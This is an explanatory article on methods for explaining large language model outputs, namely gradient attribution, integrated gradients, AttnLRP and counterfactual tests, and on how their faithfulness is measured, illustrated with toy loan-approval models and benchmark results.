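# Gradient attribution, counterfactual prompting and model compression as explanations of large language models, and their limits

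## What it takes to explain a language model's decision

Explanation methods for large language models are techniques for finding out why a model gave a particular answer. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules that somebody wrote. If a bank uses one to screen loan applications, nobody can look up the rule behind a refusal. Researchers look for the reason in three broad ways. Gradient attribution scores the words of the prompt (the text given to the model) by how strongly the output responds to each. Counterfactual prompting changes something in the prompt and compares the outputs. Compression replaces the model with a smaller or sparser one that people can read or query. Any of the three can produce an explanation that is convincing but wrong, and checking an explanation is much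 harder than producing one.

### From text to an answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are a single token, but a 12-word German title in the textbook is 27 tokens. Given some text, the model computes each token's probability of coming next, for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33.

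Suppose the text is a loan file that ends in "Decision:", and the two answers of interest are "refuse" and "approve". The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block transforms the numbers at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, describes both parts. Each part adds its results to a running total at each position. By the last layer, the total at the final position is a list of numbers, h, that summarises the text so far.

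To get from h to a next token, the model holds one further list of numbers, W_y, for every token y in the vocabulary. Multiplying h and W_y entry by entry and adding up the products gives the logit of y, the raw score of that token as a continuation:

ℓ_y = h · W_y

A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. It exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

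P(y) = exp(ℓ_y) / Σ_k exp(ℓ_k)

A decision between two answers is usually summarized by one number, the log-odds, log P(refuse) − log P(approve). Both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, leaving ℓ_refuse − ℓ_approve. If the two logits are 4.0 and 2.5, the log-odds are 1.5, and "refuse" is about 4.5 times as probable as "approve" (e to the power 1.5). *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) bases its measurements on the log-odds because outsiders can calculate them even when a company withholds the logits and shows only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, as long as both answers are among those tokens.

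The system running the model then picks a token, for instance by a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin call models that work this way autoregressive. In their example, after "all" is added, the most likely next token is "the", with a probability of 0.77. This process can make a decision harder to explain, because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. If the model answers with the single word "refuse", the prompt was its only input, but if it first writes three sentences about the applicant's finances, "refuse" may depend more on those sentences than on the applicant's file.

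### What a gradient is

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that feeds into a calculation. Each slope is the rate at which the result changes when that number changes slightly. If the slope for one entry of an embedding is 3, raising the entry by 0.01 raises the result by about 0.03. Developers compute gradients throughout training because the slopes of the prediction error show which way to adjust each weight (a number the model learns). The standard procedure, backpropagation, starts at the output and works backwards through the layers.

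An investigator can run the same procedure back to the input by holding the weights fixed and computing the slope of a logit, or of the log-odds, with respect to the embeddings of the prompt. The slope has to be taken with respect to embeddings because tokens are discrete, and no token lies one hundredth of the way from "missed" to "made".

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but a person asking about a loan usually wants to know the effect of a large one, such as removing the missed payments from their record. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that a gradient can show this only where the model is nearly linear over the whole change, and that ordinary training does not encourage this. A user with a finished model may have no way of telling whether this condition holds.

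### Three families of methods and the access they need

Gradient attribution is meant to find which words of the prompt the output depends on. It gives each token a score, and software often displays these scores as a heat map over the text. The method uses backpropagation through every layer, which requires the model's weights, so only the developers can use it unless the weights are public. Barez and colleagues regard such scores as useful for auditing and debugging but limited, because they identify the inputs that matter without showing how the model processes them.

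Counterfactual prompting tests whether a model's answer would have changed if one fact had been different. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, describe the idea as editing a single factor, keeping everything else constant and measuring the change in the output. Counting how often the answer changes (the flip rate) requires only the model's text, but finer measures require probabilities, which some companies do not reveal. For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the model's output has changed, but the flip rate does not capture this because the answer is still "yes". A related approach is to ask the model what would have changed its answer.

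Researchers who use compression study the model rather than the prompt. In pruning, which requires access to the model's weights, they delete weights or whole components and try to preserve the model's behaviour. The remaining parts may form a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce one behaviour, such as comparing two numbers. Researchers can also leave the target model unchanged and study a surrogate, a different model that is smaller or more open. This requires full access to the surrogate but only the outputs of the target, so it appeals to people outside the companies that own the largest models. However, they still have to show that what they learn about the surrogate holds for the target.

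### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process that led the model to its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticizes researchers for conflating these two separate qualities. In its example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge, because it creates unjustified confidence in the prediction.

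Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's judgments of an explanation cannot test its faithfulness, because anyone able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They do not accept better decisions by users as proof of faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with what the model computed.

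There is now some evidence that plausibility and faithfulness diverge in real models as well as in thought experiments. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested three open models on sentence pairs in which people had marked the words that justify the correct label. For plausibility, they measured the overlap between those words and the fifth of the tokens with the highest attribution scores. For faithfulness, they kept only the high-scoring tokens, deleting or replacing the rest, and measured how often this preserved the model's prediction better than keeping an equal number of random tokens. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. The test covers one dataset, and with about 400 examples per model it could easily have missed a weak correlation (below around 0.14, by Basu and Chakraborty's estimate). Even so, a benchmark that rewards agreement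 with human annotators looks like a poor substitute for a test of faithfulness.

Researchers cannot compare an explanation directly with the model's reasoning, because that reasoning is not available in a comparable form, and if it were, they would not need the explanation. They therefore rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem because different proxies can lead to different verdicts. Jacovi and Goldberg had already given up on a yes-or-no verdict, because an explanation simplifies and so will always be wrong on some input that a determined critic will find. They proposed asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose.

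### Agreement and validity

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs proposed a two-part definition that a tester can check, unlike "accurately represents the process", which can't be measured. The definition applies to a stated set of interventions (changes to the input or to the model's internal numbers) and a stated tolerance, ξ.

The first condition is agreement. The scores must predict what an intervention does, before anyone carries it out. If the scores imply that masking a token will change the logit by Δ̂ℓ, and masking it actually changes the logit by Δℓ, then agreement requires

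|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

The second condition, validity, requires that the model was trained on the kind of altered input the intervention produces. Suppose an investigator replaces the embeddings of "missed payments" with zeros. An ordinary language model was not trained on such inputs, so its output may only show how the network behaves on meaningless input. The scores could predict that output perfectly, and so meet the agreement condition, without revealing anything about the role of missed payments in real files.

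Madsen and colleagues use the two conditions to sort existing methods. Gradients don't guarantee agreement, because a slope need not match the effect of removing a word. The reasoning that a model writes before its answer doesn't guarantee agreement either, because nothing in training ties that text to the computation behind the answer. Methods that blank out words have problems with validity. Madsen and colleagues accept that each method can succeed in a particular case, but argue that nobody has grounds to count on this when the model was trained only for prediction.

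The company has a stake in this definition because it builds models designed to meet it. Its eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in tokens replaced by a special mask token, so an input with a masked word resembles the inputs it was trained on. The model also passes its computation through a layer of labelled and unlabelled concepts, which makes every logit an exact sum of concept contributions plus a remainder. Madsen and colleagues report that its benchmark results are within roughly 10% of the average of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

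Exact addition ensures agreement for the concept scores. Training with a mask token helps with validity, but it does not by itself ensure that the scores for individual words will predict the effect of masking them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise verifying the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" like any other claim, which seems right here. For ordinary models, strict validity may be out of reach. Basu and Chakraborty hold that any intervention creates inputs the model was not trained on. If so, the practical question is how much the altered input differs from the training data.

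### Two models that refuse the same applicant

Take a loan file with only two facts in it. Let x1 be 1 if the applicant has missed payments and 0 if not, and let x2 be 1 if the applicant has no income and 0 if there is one. The output f is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Model AND refuses only if both facts hold:

f = x1·x2

Model OR refuses if either holds. Its last term stops the two facts from adding up to 2:

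f = x1 + x2 − x1·x2

| Missed payments (x1) | No income (x2) | Model AND | Model OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | approves (0) | approves (0) |
| 1 | 0 | approves (0) | refuses (1) |
| 0 | 1 | approves (0) | refuses (1) |
| 1 | 1 | refuses (1) | refuses (1) |

Both models refuse an applicant with missed payments and no income. Under AND, each fact was necessary for the refusal, so the applicant could win approval by fixing either one, but under OR each was sufficient, so the applicant would have to fix both. If an explanation is the same for both models, the applicant can't use it to work out what to change.

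An explanation might give the missed payments a score of 1 and the lack of income a score of 0. Most people would find it plausible, since banks do care about missed payments. It implies that clearing the missed payments would bring f down to 0 and that finding a job would leave it at 1. The first prediction is right only for AND, and the second only for OR. So the explanation fails on agreement in both models, and inspecting the original refusal would not have revealed the failure.

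Giving each fact its own score is a problem because the facts do not act separately. How much the missed payments matter depends on whether the applicant has an income, and the product x1·x2 expresses this dependence in both formulas. Jacovi and Goldberg list, without endorsing it, the assumption behind most heat maps that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. This example is about the simplest case in which that assumption fails.

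In this example, AND and OR give different answers on two of the four possible files, so an investigator who can edit the file and resubmit it may be able to tell them apart. Barez and colleagues warn of a harder case, in which two models behave identically on every input but compute their answers differently.

The formulas also assign values to files that cannot exist. With x1 and x2 both at 0.5, model AND gives 0.25. Another rule, "take the smaller of x1 and x2", matches AND on all four real files but gives 0.5 at that point and has different slopes. Two models can therefore give the same output on every real loan file and still have different gradients.

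## How gradients score the words of a prompt

The most direct way to measure how much a word matters is to remove it and run the model again, but doing this for every token in a thousand-token prompt takes a thousand extra runs. A single backward pass gives the gradients for the whole prompt. The basic methods differ mainly in how they turn these gradients into a score for each word. Most date from 2013 to 2017, years before today's language models, and several are still in use.

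### One number per token

Let f be the output that the user wants to explain, such as the log-odds of "refuse" against "approve". Let x_t be the embedding of token t, a list of numbers x_t1, x_t2 and so on. The gradient of f has one slope for each of these numbers, often thousands per token, but a heat map needs a single number per token. Meta's open-source library Captum, described in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), can combine a token's slopes into one score.

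The plain gradient method adds up the sizes of the slopes:

S_t = Σ_k |∂f/∂x_tk|

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tried both this sum and the sum of squared slopes. With either one, the score of a three-token word is the sum of its three token scores. But S_t measures only size, so it can't show whether "missed" pushed the model towards refusal or away from it.

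Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the number it belongs to before adding:

G_t = Σ_k x_tk · ∂f/∂x_tk

This score can be positive or negative. For a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the slopes are the weights w, and G_t is exactly the drop in f when zeros replace the token's embedding. For any other model, G_t estimates this drop by assuming that the slope at the actual prompt stays the same all the way down to zero. The terms can also cancel, so a token whose dimensions contribute +3 and −3 gets a score of 0. That score may be correct for removing the whole token, but it hides that the model responds to the token at all.

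Arras and colleagues included both methods in their 2025 comparison. Each costs one forward and one backward pass.

### When the slope is flat

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a small example in which both scores fail:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. Suppose the actual input is x = 2 and the reference input, which stands for "absent", is x = 0. Removing the input lowers f from 1 to 0, so its effect is 1. But the function is flat at x = 2, so its gradient there is 0, and gradient times input gives the function's only input a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

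A gradient can be zero even for a feature that determined the output, because the output has stopped changing as that feature increases. This is called saturation. Suppose a loan model's output stops changing after the second missed payment. If the model refuses an applicant solely because of ten missed payments, the gradient for missed payments would still be zero. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced a formal requirement, called sensitivity, to rule out this failure. It states that if the input and the reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score.

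It's unclear how often large language models saturate. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* that natural language is too ambiguous for a general-purpose model to fit its training data so closely that the gradients vanish. They asked three open models to classify food recalls and recorded the smallest and largest gradient for each text. On average these were −0.03 and 0.03 for the smallest model, Gemma-2B, and −1.05 and 1.04 for Llama 3-8B. They conclude that the gradients of the two larger models are clearly distinguishable from noise. This rules out a model that is flat in every direction, but a function can be flat in one direction and steep in another, so it doesn't show that the slope for a given word matches the effect of removing that word.

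Deep networks have a second problem, which is that their gradients can differ erratically between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad, also from 2017, averages the gradient over n copies of the input, each with random noise ε_k added:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇f(x + ε_k)

The user has to choose how much noise to add, and this choice affects the score. In the saturation example, the average slope is the share of noisy copies that land below x = 1. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives about 0.02, and a standard deviation of 1 gives about 0.16. Arras and colleagues point out that a user who doesn't already know the right explanation has no basis for choosing such settings. For that reason, and because of the extra computation, they left SmoothGrad and integrated gradients out of their comparison.

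### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects slopes all the way from the reference input x′ to the actual input x. For feature i (one embedding dimension of one token) the score is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The model receives the reference at α = 0, the real prompt at α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. The integral is the average slope along the straight line from the reference to the prompt, and the factor in front is the feature's total change along that line.

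In the saturation example, the blend at α is 2α. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 afterwards. The average slope is therefore 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the effect of removal.

This is no accident. By the chain rule, the rate at which f changes as α increases is Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so

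Σ_i IG_i = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. It implies that if only one feature differs from the reference, that feature's score equals the full change in output, so integrated gradients always satisfy sensitivity.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points, each of which requires one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5% of the exact value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness means the scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so if they don't, the user needs more points.

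In one application, they trained a small network to predict what type of answer a question calls for, then looked at which words received high scores. Most were sensible, such as "how many" for questions with numerical answers. But in a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the word "charles" was a trigger for "yes or no", an accidental correlation that the developers would want to know about.

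Sundararajan and colleagues justified their method by axioms. They had found that no experiment they could think of was able to separate the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the model or of the altered inputs. Besides sensitivity and completeness, they asked for the following:

- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same scores.
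- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on must get 0.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that play interchangeable roles and have equal values must get equal scores.

The original argument for integrated gradients uses a theorem from economics about dividing a project's cost among its participants. According to this argument, any method with implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness must integrate gradients along some path, and the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry. Other researchers later found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, repaired the result with four alternative sets of axioms, each of which singles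 out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

But the uniqueness proof is only as persuasive as its axioms, and there are reasonable alternatives. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are computed by switching features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time and averaging the resulting changes over all possible orders. For f = min(x1, x2), with the reference at (0, 0) and the input at (1, 3), integrated gradients give x1 the full score of 1, because x1 is smaller along the path. Shapley values give each feature 0.5, because whichever one switches second produces the whole change. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves called the preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

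### The loan models under gradients

The loan models AND and OR illustrate a drawback of completeness. The input is an applicant with both problems, (1, 1), whom both models refuse, and the reference is an applicant with neither problem, (0, 0).

For AND, f = x1·x2 and the slope for x1 is x2, so the plain gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for each fact. For OR, f = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 and the slope for x1 is 1 − x2, so the plain gradient at (1, 1) is 0 for each fact.

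The gradients here exactly equal the effects of removing one fact, because each formula is linear in x1 when x2 is fixed, so the slope is constant from x1 = 1 to x1 = 0. A plain gradient can be used to distinguish the two models, unlike many methods that are more elaborate.

On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α. The slope for x1 is α under AND and 1 − α under OR. Both average 0.5:

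AND: ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.5

OR: ∫₀¹ (1 − α) dα = 0.5

Integrated gradients thus give each fact a score of 0.5 in both models and do not distinguish the two models. A different path or more integration points would not help. In both models f rises from 0 to 1, so by completeness the scores must add up to 1. The two facts are interchangeable, so by symmetry their scores must be equal. Every method that satisfies both axioms, including Shapley values, therefore gives each fact 0.5.

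The success of the plain gradient is fragile. Consider a third model:

g = min(1, max(0, 3(x1 + x2) − 4))

This function makes the same decision as AND on all four possible files. But at (1, 1) the inner expression equals 2, which is above the cap of 1, so the function is flat there and both gradients are 0, the same scores that OR gets.

Removal can also mislead. It scores both facts 0 for OR, which correctly shows that neither was necessary for the refusal, but a reader could easily conclude that neither mattered.

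### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced for image classifiers in 2015, starts from the output rather than from slopes. It treats the value of f as "relevance" and divides it among the parts of the last layer, then among the parts of the layer before, and so on back to the embeddings. Its guiding principle, conservation, is that the total relevance must be the same in every layer.

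In a linear layer, each output z_j is a sum of contributions z_i·w_ij. The rule hands relevance back in proportion to them:

R_i = Σ_j (z_i·w_ij / z_j) · R_j

If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to an output of 10, they receive 60% and 40% of its relevance. Implementations add a tiny constant ε to the denominator, here 10, to avoid dividing by zero. Where a layer applies a function to each number separately, the relevance passes through unchanged.

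Transformers also contain operations that these rules don't cover. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the main reasons simple gradient explanations were unreliable, and adapted LRP by holding the attention weights constant. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) worked out rules that propagate relevance through the attention weights too.

Attention compares the current position with every position it can draw on, and a softmax converts the results into weights A that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum O = A·V, where V holds the content of each position. A token can therefore affect the output through its own content or by changing the weights on other tokens' content, and holding A constant ignores the second effect.

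Each entry of O is a sum of products A_ji·V_ip. AttnLRP first shares out the relevance among the products in proportion to their size, then splits each product's share equally between its two factors. The weight's part is

R(A_ji) = Σ_p (A_ji·V_ip / 2O_jp) · R(O_jp)

The split is equal because neither factor has any effect without the other. Achtibat and colleagues show that Shapley values with a reference of zero give the same split.

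The relevance that reaches the attention weights must then pass back through the softmax. If x_i is an input to the softmax, s_i the matching output and R′_i the relevance arriving there, the rule is

R_i = x_i · (R′_i − s_i · Σ_j R′_j)

The softmax step does not conserve relevance. When all N of its inputs are zero, it still returns 1/N for each, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues attribute that part to a hidden constant and do not pass it further back.

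Normalisation layers divide the numbers at each position by a measure of their overall size. If every number doubles, the divisor doubles too and the result stays the same. Gradient times input measures the response to this kind of uniform scaling, so its terms sum to nearly zero across such a layer. Achtibat and colleagues calculate that the constant term in the layer's linear approximation would absorb about 99% of the relevance at each normalisation layer. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a fixed number, which makes the layer linear and lets the relevance pass through, but it therefore ignores any influence a number has through the divisor.

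All these rules sound as if they need special code for every layer, but Arras and colleagues proved that one slightly modified backward pass is enough. For a linear layer, gradient times input already gives the LRP rule. For the other operations, they rewrite the formula so that its value stays the same while its gradient changes, using a standard software command that makes the backward pass treat a quantity as constant. A product a·b, for instance, becomes

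½·a·b + [½·a·b]

where the brackets mark the constant part. The value is still a·b. The slope for a is now ½b, and multiplying by a gives ½·a·b, exactly half the relevance. A function g(z) becomes z·[g(z)/z], and in normalisation the brackets go around the divisor. The softmax needs no change, because its rule already is gradient times input. After one backward pass, multiplying the resulting gradients by the embeddings gives the AttnLRP scores.

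In timing tests, this ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as LXT, Achtibat and colleagues' software library, which computed relevance explicitly at each layer. LXT is still under active development and also includes a slower version that computes relevance explicitly.

The same pass also scores every internal neuron. Achtibat and colleagues gave Phi-1.5 an unfinished sentence about where ice bears live, and the model completed it with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they found a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. They then switched it off and amplified a neuron they had found with a sentence about children and sugar. With both changes, the model placed the ice bears among the treats of a candy store.

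### What AttnLRP gives for the small examples

For model AND at (1, 1), the output of 1 is a single product, so AttnLRP gives each fact 0.5. For model OR, the output is the sum of 1, 1 and −1. Each fact gets 1 from its own term and −0.5 from the product term, for a total of 0.5. AttnLRP therefore can't distinguish the two models either.

LRP with these rules also fails on the saturated function, although Sundararajan and colleagues counted LRP among the methods that avoid this failure. At x = 2, max(0, 1 − x) is 0, so the constant 1 accounts for the entire output and x gets a score of 0. In a network made only of linear layers and functions of the form max(0, z), the rules reduce to gradient times input.

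| Method | AND at (1, 1) | OR at (1, 1) | Saturated function at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| AttnLRP | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

AttnLRP scores can depend on the order in which a model multiplies its terms, even when the result is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example f = x1·x2·x3 with the values 2, 3 and 4, so that f = 24. AttnLRP splits the score equally between the two factors of each product. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, x3 gets half of the 24, and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), they are 12, 6 and 6. In a loan model that refused only when three facts held together, the order of multiplication would decide which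 fact got half the score. The effect also appeared in two small attention networks without a softmax, which computed the same function on images of digits but multiplied in different orders. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79, while integrated gradients, which depend only on the function, gave identical scores. An ordinary transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, which prevents this kind of regrouping, so the result shows a weakness in the rule more than it measures the error in real models.

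*Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier versions of LRP for transformers assign no relevance to information about each token's position in the text, which a transformer needs. They therefore break conservation and miss any influence that comes from word order.

Despite these objections, AttnLRP is now commonly used. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use it to investigate why language models fail on benchmarks. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP's gradient-times-input form to forecasting models, averaging the absolute scores over many examples to get one score per input variable. Integrated gradients are also still used, for instance as a comparison method in You and colleagues' experiments.

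### The reference input

Integrated gradients require the user to choose a reference. Gradient times input always uses the zero embedding, because multiplying the slope by the whole embedding estimates how much the output would change if the embedding shrank to zero.

A black picture is a natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended embeddings of all zeros. They acknowledged that no token has such an embedding, so this is not a valid input, but argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero a natural way to represent a word with no importance. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, lists padding tokens, mask tokens, the average of all embeddings and unrelated text as alternatives. According to the notes, the choice can change the scores dramatically.

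The blends between reference and prompt don't correspond to real text either. A 2024 variant, uniform discretized integrated gradients, bends the path to keep it closer to the embeddings of actual words. This makes the inputs more like those the model was trained on, though most still don't correspond to real text.

The scores for the loan models depend heavily on the reference. Suppose the reference is an applicant with no income but a clean payment record, (0, 1), instead of (0, 0). Only x1 now changes along the path, while x2 stays at 1. The slope for x1 is 1 throughout under AND and 0 throughout under OR, so the missed payments get scores of 1 and 0 respectively. Integrated gradients now gives the two models different scores, but the result has two limitations. Lack of income gets 0 in both models only because the reference applicant has no income either. And since only one input differs,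 the score for missed payments equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 1), which can be found by running the model twice, without gradients.

With real text, the best reference is therefore often a realistic alternative to the original word. For methods that replace words, Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that fit the context, such as swapping one city's name for another, so that the result still resembles natural text.

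### The output to explain

The user also has to choose f. The obvious candidate, the logit of the token that the model produced, reflects both why the model prefers "refuse" to "approve" and why any decision word is likely at this point. Suppose the word "Decision" at the end of the file adds 2.0 to the logits of both answers, while "missed" adds 1.0 to "refuse" and takes 0.5 away from "approve". In an explanation of the "refuse" logit, "Decision" is then twice as important as "missed", even though it had no effect on the outcome for the applicant.

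Contrastive attribution explains the log-odds instead, which are the difference between the two logits:

Δℓ = ℓ_refuse − ℓ_approve = h · (W_refuse − W_approve)

Taking the difference between two logits cancels anything that raises both equally. In the example, "Decision" now scores 0 and "missed" scores 1.5. A single logit also has no fixed meaning, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Contrastive explanations of language models date from 2022, and are used by Arras and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues. Arras and colleagues study sentences in which the model must choose between the singular and plural form of a verb. The difference between the two logits separates the words that determine whether the verb is singular or plural from everything that only makes a verb likely.

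Using Δℓ adds negligible computation. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so a single backward pass from Δℓ is enough. Integrated gradients likewise needs only one backward pass from Δℓ at each step.

Probabilities are a worse target than log-odds, because they flatten out as the model becomes confident. If "refuse" and "approve" are the only likely answers and P is the probability of "refuse", then

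∂P/∂x = P(1 − P) · ∂(log-odds)/∂x

At P = 0.99, every slope shrinks to about a hundredth. For the plain gradient, this changes only the scale, since the factor is the same for every token. For integrated gradients, it can change the ranking, because the factor varies along the path and the points where the model is undecided count the most. Achtibat and colleagues left out the final softmax for nearly all the methods they compared. When a user supplies a target text, Captum instead explains the text's log-probability, summed over its tokens, which also flattens out as P approaches 1.

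A contrastive score depends on which alternative the model's answer is compared with. The words that made the model output "refuse" rather than "approve" may not be the ones that made it output "refuse" rather than "refer" (the file to a human officer), so the user has to decide which question the applicant is asking. The two answers must also differ at a single token. Arras and colleagues discarded every sentence in which either form of the verb took up more than one token. This was easy in a test of grammar but would be harder with a letter explaining a refusal.

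## Testing whether gradient scores are faithful

Attribution methods often give different scores for the same prompt, and nobody has correct scores to compare them with. Agreement between two methods is weak evidence that their scores are correct, because both may be wrong in the same way. Researchers therefore test the scores against the model's behaviour.

In an early test from 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers and computed the heat maps again. Some popular methods produced almost the same maps as before, so those maps could hardly depend on what the network had learned. Plain gradients passed the test, but passing shows only that the scores depend on the weights in some way, not that they are right.

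Researchers can also add an artificial shortcut to the training data, such as a nonsense word that always accompanies one label, and check whether a method finds it. The results depend on the model and the task, so Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, conclude that a method's success on a model trained this way is weak evidence that it is faithful on the model a user actually has.

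### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most current tests delete words from the prompt. Let x be the full prompt, r the words with the highest scores (say, the top fifth), and P the probability of the model's original answer. ERASER, a benchmark from 2020, made two measures standard:

comprehensiveness = P(x) − P(x without r)

sufficiency = P(x) − P(r alone)

If the scores are faithful, deleting the top words should weaken the prediction, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those words should preserve the prediction, so sufficiency in this form should be low. Many later versions reverse sufficiency so that higher is better.

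The two measures can disagree about the same explanation. Suppose an explanation of the refusal at (1, 1) names only the missed payments. Under model AND, the refusal disappears without them, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best value. But the missed payments alone don't produce a refusal, so sufficiency is also 1, the worst value. Under model OR, both measures are 0, which is the worst comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency. The measures therefore distinguish the two models, which integrated gradients could not do. But they don't show that the missed payments were the right fact to name, because an explanation that names only the lack of income gets the same scores.

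Model OR also shows how redundancy can make a deletion test misleading. Deleting the missed payments has no effect because the lack of income is enough for a refusal. But after that deletion, the refusal depends on the lack of income, whose gradient rises from 0 to 1. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore delete a tenth of the words, recompute the scores on the rest, and repeat until no words remain.

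### Random words as a control

Deleting most of a text will damage almost any prediction, whichever words are removed, so a high comprehensiveness score may only reflect how much text was deleted. One control is to delete the same number of words at random and compare the scores. Basu and Chakraborty built their ICE framework, published in March 2026, around this comparison.

ICE tests sufficiency. It keeps the top fifth of the tokens and measures how much of the prediction survives:

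retention = (s(r) − s(∅)) / (s(x) − s(∅))

Here s is the model's score for its original answer, and ∅ is the prompt template with no text. In the paper's example, a model rates "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. Retention is 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%. ICE repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of the same size. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance would win about 50% of the time.

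Basu and Chakraborty ran this test on seven open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English tasks. They compared gradient scores with attention scores, which rank tokens by the attention weights they receive. When they deleted the other words, gradient scores did worse than random words, with win rates below 50%, in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Attention scores did worse than random words in 4 of the 28. In the bad cases for gradients, the highest scores often went to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", rather than to words like "gorgeous".

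Nine of the 18 win rates lie between 45% and 50%, which is closer to uninformative than to misleading, so "worse than random" is a little strong for some of these results. The lowest win rate, for GPT-2 on sentence pairs, was 29.5%. At the other extreme, gradient scores for Llama 3.1-8B on the same task had a win rate of 97.2%. A user therefore can't infer much about one model from a method's record on another. Looking at the highlighted words won't establish whether the scores are faithful either, because win rates had no detectable correlation with human rationales.

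Basu and Chakraborty also applied ERASER's raw comprehensiveness and the ICE win rate to the written reasoning of larger models, deleting sentences instead of words. The two measures led to different verdicts in 53 of 120 cases. In 49 of those, the raw score was favourable but the ICE comparison with random deletions was not.

### The way of removing words changes the result

ICE can also replace the other words instead of deleting them, which keeps the text at its original length. The replacements are drawn from other examples and exclude words that give away the label. In the film example, the model then receives "gorgeous a seductive an", retention falls from 79% to 39%, and the win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

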